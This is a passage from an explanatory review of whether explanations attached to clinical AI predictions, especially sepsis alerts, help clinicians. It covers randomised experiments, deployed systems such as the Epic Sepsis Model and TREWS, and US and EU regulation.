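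Decision times suggest that explanations can make it easier to agree with the tool. Participants who agreed with it took a median of 38 seconds per patient with explanations and 48 seconds without them. Those who disagreed took 84 seconds with explanations and 61 without, though this difference was not significant. Wysocki and colleagues see the faster agreement as a sign of confirmation bias and the slower disagreement as a sign of useful reflection. But participants always saw the cases with explanations second, so practice could account for some of the faster agreement.

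*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, which randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which was 73.0% without any model. Each clinician then saw three patients with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one.

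The biased models had learned shortcuts. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-ray, and those for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heat map |
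|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased models, and this difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment therefore gives no evidence of meaningful protection, but the interval is wide enough that the true effect could be slightly harmful or could undo more than half of the loss.

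Explanations also added little when the model's predictions were good. The imaging review describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and then with heat maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions, and to 88.5% with the heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not significant.

### Treatment decisions in sepsis

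Two experiments with intensive-care staff used the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. It sorts patients into 750 groups and picks the treatment associated with the best survival in each group's past records. Doctors disagree about the right doses, so the experiments could measure whether explanations changed decisions, but not whether the changes were improvements.

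In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed for the next hour, using records from MIMIC-III. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information. The table shows how far average doses moved, up or down, from those of doctors who saw only the record.

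| Added information | Shift in fluid, mL per hour | Shift in vasopressor, µg per kg per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Doses that other doctors had given | 70 | 0.04 |
| Model's recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| Recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The recommendations clearly influenced doctors, and adding an explanation did not increase that influence. On a scale from 1 to 5, doctors in training rated the explanations' usefulness at 2.22 and senior doctors at 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor followed the explained advice. A hospital that chooses between alerts by asking doctors which explanation they find useful may therefore learn little about which alert would affect treatment.

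In the smaller study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while treating four patients from MIMIC-IV. They treated the first without the model, then saw a text recommendation, a recommendation with a SHAP chart, and finally a chart of five alternative treatments. On seven-point scales, they rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with text alone, and its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they chose the same combination of treatments as the model in about 42% of cases whichever version they saw, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation.

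Agreement rates omit much of what the clinicians did. Seven ignored the advice throughout, but twelve "negotiated" with it by accepting one part and rejecting or delaying another. One doctor, for example, agreed with a small dose of vasopressor but would have given fluids first and waited a couple of hours. Another was content to let the model set the amount of fluid after agreeing that the patient needed some.

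The explanations in both experiments could also help show why the model put a patient in a group, but not why that group should get more fluid. Nagendran and colleagues listed the five measurements in which the patient was closest to the group's average. Sivaraman and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict group membership and calculated SHAP values for those classifiers. One clinician noticed the missing reasoning about treatment, asked why low blood urea nitrogen would favour fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the advice. A faithful explanation of the dose itself might have influenced clinicians more, or it might have exposed more errors.

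Later experiments get around the lack of a right answer by including advice that most doctors would consider dangerous. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) describes an experiment in which physicians examined a mannequin and the records of six simulated sepsis patients, with an experimenter playing the nurse. In a pilot, doctors agreed with 93% of the labels that marked recommendations as safe or unsafe. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) reports a similar simulation in which physicians changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the model's advice. Physicians whose first dose was unusual were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice, so a hospital couldn't easily identify in advance who needs protection. Because the advice had such a strong influence, the important test of an explanation is whether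 it reduces changes towards unsafe doses.

### What intensive-care staff ask for

Interviews can show what the experiments have left out, though not whether an explanation works. *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) interviewed six intensive-care and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. The intensive-care staff imagined an alarm for a cardiac arrest they had not suspected. Most of the ten already knew something about clinical machine learning, so they may not represent their colleagues.

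The clinicians wanted to know which variables drove a prediction, so they could compare these with their own judgement. They also wanted to see the change in the patient's condition that led to it, how certain the prediction was, and what information the model lacked. They wanted the explanation to help them decide what to do next, such as examining the patient or ordering another laboratory test. They were less interested in similar past patients, because nobody has time to study those in an emergency.

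By these standards, the woman's alert is poor. It gives her lactate as 3.8 but omits when staff took the blood, and it gives her heart rate as 118 but omits that it rose from 92 in six hours. Tonekaboni and colleagues use age as an example of a reason that is unhelpful when patients of all ages get the same follow-up.

Later studies found that clinicians wanted some of the same things. In the survey by Wysocki and colleagues, 22 of 23 participants wanted to know how uncertain a recommendation was, and 20 wanted to know which features contributed. The clinicians treating sepsis with the AI Clinician often wanted more information from the bedside. Without being asked, 11 of the 24 said they would next do a test, such as raising the patient's legs or an ultrasound scan, to see whether more fluid would help. Several also objected to the model's four-hour steps because they would check the effect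 of fluids within an hour or two.

Software that suggests a next test alongside a sepsis alert can trigger further alerts through its own suggestions if the model uses test orders to predict risk. If the software suggested a lactate test for the man in the next bed and his doctor ordered one, the toy model would raise his risk from 0.14 to 0.31 and trigger an alert, even if the result were a healthy 1.0. Before adding such suggestions, a developer should check how the predicted risk changes when the suggested test comes back normal.

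### False reassurance or a way to catch errors

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, published in 2021, argue that hospitals shouldn't rely on explanations of individual predictions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation shows which inputs influenced a prediction, but it doesn't show whether the model used them sensibly.
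2. The doctor has to fill that gap, and tends to assume that the model reasoned as a doctor would.
3. A plausible explanation can therefore reassure the doctor whether the prediction is right or wrong.
4. The explanation method can also misdescribe the model, which adds a second source of error.
5. Hospitals should therefore establish that a model is safe by testing it thoroughly on their own and other hospitals' patients.

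Babic and colleagues made a related argument the same year, summarised in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. They call the false sense of insight that explanations can give "ersatz understanding". Both arguments leave room for developers to use explanations. Ghassemi recommended using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, in a talk reported in Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

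In the strongest reply, *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept that heat maps are ambiguous, because highlighting a kidney doesn't show what the model detected there. But they argue that an entry in a health record, such as a glucose value, has a clear meaning. A doctor who sees that a model has treated a worrying result as harmless can distrust that prediction and report the fault. Enough such reports could reveal a problem that affects many patients. They also argue that a hospital can require both validation and explanation.

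There is good evidence that explanations help people catch errors when they examine a whole model. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a mortality model trained on MIMIC-III in which a priest's visit strongly predicted imminent death. The model could mispredict in a hospital where priests visit more patients, and a developer who knows about the pattern can remove it. But this finding came from a closer look at how the model worked, which Ghassemi and colleagues would also support, so it doesn't show that a doctor responding to one patient's alert would have noticed the pattern.

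The experiments on bedside decisions mostly support Ghassemi and colleagues. Clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues performed much worse with a biased model, even when the heat map highlighted the wrong part of the X-ray. Nearly half of the participants in the CORONET study followed its wrong advice even though it listed named inputs, which Cinà and colleagues could argue are easier to question ("age 84", for example) than a bright patch on a bone. In the prescribing experiment, several doctors said the listed variables were physiologically implausible, yet on average doctors changed their doses about as much after explained advice as after unexplained advice.

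Validation would have caught some of these faults. Comparing the pneumonia model's errors in patients over and under 80 would have exposed the shortcut before any clinician saw the model. But CORONET had passed external validation and still gave unsafe advice for patients with problems it did not cover. Doctors can't tell from validation results whether a particular patient is one of the exceptions, so the screen still has to show the model's limits.

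The reply from Cinà and colleagues also depends on individual entries having a clear meaning. Entries in sparse intensive-care records often lack one, and a doctor can't check "lactate 3.8" as a reason for a prediction without knowing whether the model used the result, the fact that the test was ordered, or an old value.

A better test would keep the prediction fixed and change only the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes such a test for insulin doses. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the features and their contributions to create faulty explanations, and clinicians chose doses without knowing about the shuffling. The main score combined accuracy with confidence. A sepsis version should report the two separately, because a faulty explanation that only makes doctors more confident is harmful.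 If doctors did equally well with real and shuffled explanations, for both correct and incorrect sepsis predictions, that would be strong evidence against relying on explanations to catch errors.

### Old and filled-in values

No published experiment seems to have tested whether it helps to tell clinicians which reasons rest on old or imputed values. Brown and colleagues came closest, because their charts plotted each variable over time. One of their rules combined a lactate result from 20.4 hours after admission with a heart rate from 25.8 hours, so a reader could see that the lactate result was more than five hours older than the heart rate. But they did not compare these charts with a version that hid the times, and they don't describe any marking for imputed values. The omission is surprising because the clinicians in Toronto had asked to know what information a model lacked.

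Researchers could run the experiment fairly easily with patients like the man whose lactate was 4.0 six hours ago and would now be 1.8. One group of doctors would read "lactate 4.0" as a reason for the alert, and another would read "lactate 4.0, six hours ago". For patients who had never had the test, the second group would read "lactate not measured, typical value assumed". The doctors could then order a new test, start treatment or dismiss the alert. Since the researchers would know the later results, they could count how often each group treated a patient based on a lactate value that was no longer accurate.

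## Explanations in deployed sepsis alerts

Hundreds of hospitals already run sepsis models on current patients. Four of the best known are the Epic Sepsis Model, TREWS, Sepsis Watch and COMPOSER. Researchers have evaluated the alerts from all four, counting the septic patients they catch and the false alarms they raise. No published study seems to have compared any of these alerts with and without its explanation, so nobody knows how much of an alert's benefit comes from the explanation.

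| System | What staff receive | Recent evidence on the alert | Evidence on the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, version 2 | A score from 0 to 100, with an alert above a threshold the hospital chooses | Three US evaluations in 2026 | None apparent |
| TREWS | An alert page listing the measurements used, with stars beside the most important | Results from five hospitals in 2022 | Interviews with 20 clinicians |
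| Sepsis Watch | A risk that a dedicated nurse monitors and discusses with physicians | Validation in four outside emergency departments in 2025 | No patient-level explanation to test |
| COMPOSER | An alert to the nurse with the model's main reasons | Study of care before and after launch, 2024 | None apparent |

### Stars on a list

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, uses feature occlusion to choose which measurements to mark with a star. As *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes, the software replaces each value in turn with the population mean, records how much the predicted risk changes, and stars the measurements that change it most.

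The method ranks changes by size alone, so a reassuring blood pressure can get a star just as a worrying lactate can. A value close to the mean can hardly get one. The man whose lactate had fallen to a nearly typical 1.8 would probably get no star for it, although having the test had raised his predicted risk by about seven percentage points.

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital, all of whom had used TREWS for at least six months. The clinicians had little time to look at feature importance, and they did not think that understanding the system's logic for one patient would change their decision. TREWS combines many measurements into a learned risk score, but some clinicians believed that it checked each value against a fixed threshold, as the hospital's previous alert had done. These users had not learned from the starred list how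 the model worked.

Clinicians still used the system. Across five hospitals, they entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of death was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment, according to the summary in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026). Response times were not randomised, and clinicians may respond faster to patients who are easier to diagnose and treat. Even if the alert saved lives, the comparison can't separate the effect of the stars from the effect of being told to look at the patient.

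### What an alert changes at the bedside

A survey asked staff about the effects of 362 alerts from EWS 2.0, another machine-learning alert system. It received answers from 180 nurses and 107 providers (physicians and advanced practice staff). Thirty percent of the nurses and 9% of the providers said the alert had changed how they managed the patient.

*Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system* reports an earlier count of the same survey, at 247 alerts, in more detail. Clinicians gave their answers within six hours of the alert, except that the abstract gives no time for the answers about management.

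| Answer | Nurses | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the patient had sepsis | 38% | 67% |
| Found something new after responding to the alert | 20% | 10% |
| Did not change their view of the patient's risk | 58% | 64% |
| Found the alert helpful | 40% | 13% |
| Changed management | 28% | 6% |

Two-thirds of the providers already thought the patient had sepsis, so the alert was unlikely to change their minds. Staff who found the alert unhelpful complained that it responded to irrelevant findings or to abnormalities they already knew about. A more faithful explanation would not have helped with the second complaint, and might have made the problem more obvious by showing that the score depended on a result the doctor had already read.

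By 48 hours, the share of providers who found the alert helpful had risen to 33%. But only 30 providers answered the second questionnaire, and they may have been the more interested ones.

Nurses benefited more from the alert than providers did, which fits how COMPOSER works at its San Diego hospitals, where the alert goes to the nurse, who decides whether to tell a physician. Nurses told physicians about roughly 55% of alerts, and *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that those patients were more likely to get antibiotics in time. It suggests this as one reason mortality fell after the launch. But nurses presumably told physicians about the patients who looked most ill, and physicians would have treated many of those quickly anyway.

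The reasons listed with a sepsis alert may influence which patients nurses report to a physician. A hospital could test this by showing the reasons on a random half of alerts, then comparing how many patients with and without sepsis the nurses reported in each half.

### Scores that follow the staff

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, with antibiotics among the inputs. In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation covering 38,455 hospitalisations. Azamfirei and colleagues report that the model had an AUROC of 0.63 in this validation and flagged 33% of septic patients, and that only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. According to Kamran and colleagues, the validation also found that scores often crossed the alert threshold only after staff had given antibiotics or measured lactate.

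In Michigan, the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when Kamran and colleagues excluded predictions made after the first order that suggested sepsis. To find out how much of this fall came from having less data early in the stay, they built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

Performance fell by 0.09 for a model without access to orders and by 0.15 for Epic's. Most of Epic's drop probably came from predicting earlier in the stay, so the remaining 0.06 is a better estimate than the full 0.15 of how much its performance depended on orders. The estimate is rough because nursing scores can also reflect staff concern. Without orders, neither model could do much better than chance before staff had acted, which shows how hard early prediction is.

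### The updated Epic model

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 still used the first. These figures come from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, who tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems.

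The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, much better than the result from Michigan. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, it was still between 0.80 and 0.90, so the new version does not seem to depend heavily on those three orders. However, with the threshold set to catch 60% of septic patients, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

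Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy of the sepsis model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they excluded predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics. This offers little reassurance, because they had defined sepsis onset as the earlier of the culture and the antibiotics, so their main analysis had already excluded nearly all such predictions.

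Lactate orders are the better test because they are not part of that definition. Counting only predictions made before the first lactate order cut the AUROC to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with this figure. Some of the drop may have occurred because the restriction left mainly patients who had a lactate test at some point, so the model had to rank a sicker and more uniform group. Average precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38, as it would in a group where sepsis was more common.

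At Mass General Brigham, the model's AUROC for sepsis within the next eight hours was lowest in intensive care, at 0.76, compared with 0.82 on the wards and 0.90 in the emergency department. The model accepts missing values without imputation, except that it treats a missing oxygen record as room air. A faithful explanation might therefore have to mention that a test was not ordered.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the version without local retraining on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

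Part of the gap arises because Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay. Most sepsis in their data began in the first 12 hours, and scores were also highest just after admission, so an analysis that pools all hours credits a model for giving new arrivals higher scores. The lack of local retraining may also explain some of the gap, since Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 over the same eight-hour window.

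The hourly figures are closer to what someone reading explanations would experience. At the alert threshold, there were 24 false alerts for every true one. If each alert came with a list of reasons, 24 out of 25 lists would explain a prediction of sepsis that did not come true in the next eight hours. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to reduce the number staff receive, lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because an early false alert could mute a later correct one.

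None of the three evaluations tested an explanation. At Mass General Brigham and in the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the model ran silently, so clinicians did not even see the score.

### Correct reasons that come too late

Suppose a model with antibiotics among its inputs is monitoring the woman who had bowel surgery and has not yet issued an alert. Her doctor sends blood cultures at hour 8 and starts antibiotics at hour 9. At hour 10 the laboratory reports her platelets and creatinine, her score crosses the threshold, and the alert lists "antibiotics started, creatinine 1.5, platelets 140".

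That list is of no use to the patient's doctor, who suspected sepsis two hours ago and has already treated it. The first reason is the doctor's own decision, and the other two confirm what the doctor already thought. Yet the list could pass every test of an explanation described so far. Removing any of the three inputs lowers the predicted risk, rerunning the software gives the same list, and a specialist would agree with all of it.

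The first version of Epic's sepsis model seems to have usually flagged patients late. In Michigan, about three-quarters of its correct flags came only after the patient had met the sepsis criteria or staff had placed an order that suggested sepsis. Even a perfect explanation method would not have made those flags earlier.

*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, a survey from January 2026, asked junior doctors about a sepsis alert and its accompanying treatment adviser. Of the 67 who found one or both unhelpful, 69% said the alert was redundant because septic patients already had the right orders, and 75% said it often went off for patients who were clearly not septic.

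Even a late alert can help a nurse learn what the doctor suspects, or help a busy team notice that nobody has repeated the lactate. The clinicians who used TREWS valued it partly for coordinating care and deciding whom to see next. A list of what remains to be done is useful for those purposes, but an attribution doesn't provide one.

Developers could address this problem by having the software check the order list before it shows an explanation. If cultures and antibiotics are already under way, the software could display that instead of the reasons, or withhold the alert. Developers could also evaluate explanations only on alerts that come before the first order, when a doctor might learn something from them.

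### Trust without reasons for each patient

Duke University's hospital introduced Sepsis Watch in 2018. Its developers argued in *The Human Body Is a Black Box* (2020) that interpretability alone can't make such a tool accountable. They put more weight on defining the clinical problem carefully, working with the staff who would use the tool, respecting professional judgement and collecting continual feedback. A nurse watches the scores and talks to the physician, who can ask the nurse questions before deciding on treatment.

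*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports interviews with 15 emergency physicians and rapid response nurses, most of whom were unfamiliar with machine learning. The interviews suggest that staff can come to trust a system without that familiarity. Their trust depended on how accurate and useful the tool had seemed in their own work, and they valued the human communication around it.

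External validation supports the accuracy of Sepsis Watch. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the model at Summa Health, a community health system, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that its AUROC there was between 0.906 and 0.960 over 205,005 encounters in four emergency departments. Average precision was only 0.18 to 0.25, so nurses still have many false alarms to sort through.

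Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues (2020) call explainability "an absolute necessity" in *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness*. They argue that a wrong prediction can do grave harm, and that clinicians need to see the model's reasoning to recognise which predictions are wrong. Their model, built on Danish hospital records, traces each predicted risk back through the network to the inputs. For one patient with a predicted sepsis risk of 76%, it highlighted fast breathing, a fast pulse and low albumin.

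That list would be easy to read at the bedside, but Lauritsen and colleagues did not test whether it helped anyone spot a wrong prediction. They left the comparison of explanations with clinicians to later work. The experiments on bedside decisions give little reason to assume that comparison would have gone well.

TREWS displays the findings behind each alert, but interviews with physicians only partly support the case for such explanations. Physicians wanted evidence they could check, but they looked for it mainly in the patient. At their request, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, so that physicians would have something to see. This made the alerts easier to believe but somewhat reduced the warning time. Opinion elsewhere is mixed. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff views, lists opaque algorithms, false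 alarms and low precision among the reasons some professionals gave for distrust.

Present evidence favors Duke's approach as a way to get staff to use an alert, but their use of it doesn't show that their trust is well placed. Clinicians who judge a system by experience may remember a patient it caught without ever hearing about one it missed. A validated model can still fail particular patients, as CORONET did, and Lauritsen and colleagues are right that somebody has to catch those failures.

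COMPOSER can catch some errors without an explanation. It returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk when a record is too unlike those the model was trained on, and a doctor can understand that result without interpreting a list of reasons. This check covers only unfamiliar records, so the model can still be wrong about a patient who looks ordinary.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from being classed as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One condition is that a clinician can "independently review the basis" for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

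In its 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treated software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a medical device, even if the software listed reasons for the alarm. One concern was that people under time pressure tend to accept what a machine suggests. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, so the 2022 wording on time-critical alerts may no longer reflect its position.

The FDA has authorised at least one sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which calculates risk from 22 measurements. Azamfirei and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.81 in external validation and point out that such figures are not evidence of faster treatment or better survival. AUROC also does not measure whether an explanation is faithful.

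The European Union's AI Act classifies AI in many medical devices as high-risk. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for the hospital to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limits and, where applicable, describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as 2 August 2028, so developers need to check which date applies.

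The Cures Act and Article 13 address whether a clinician or hospital can understand and review the output. Neither sets a test of faithfulness or prescribes a removal test, a substitution rule or a minimum score. A developer could give "lactate 3.8" as the basis for an alert, and a doctor could review it and find it sensible, without anyone having checked whether the model used the lactate result or only the fact that the test was ordered.
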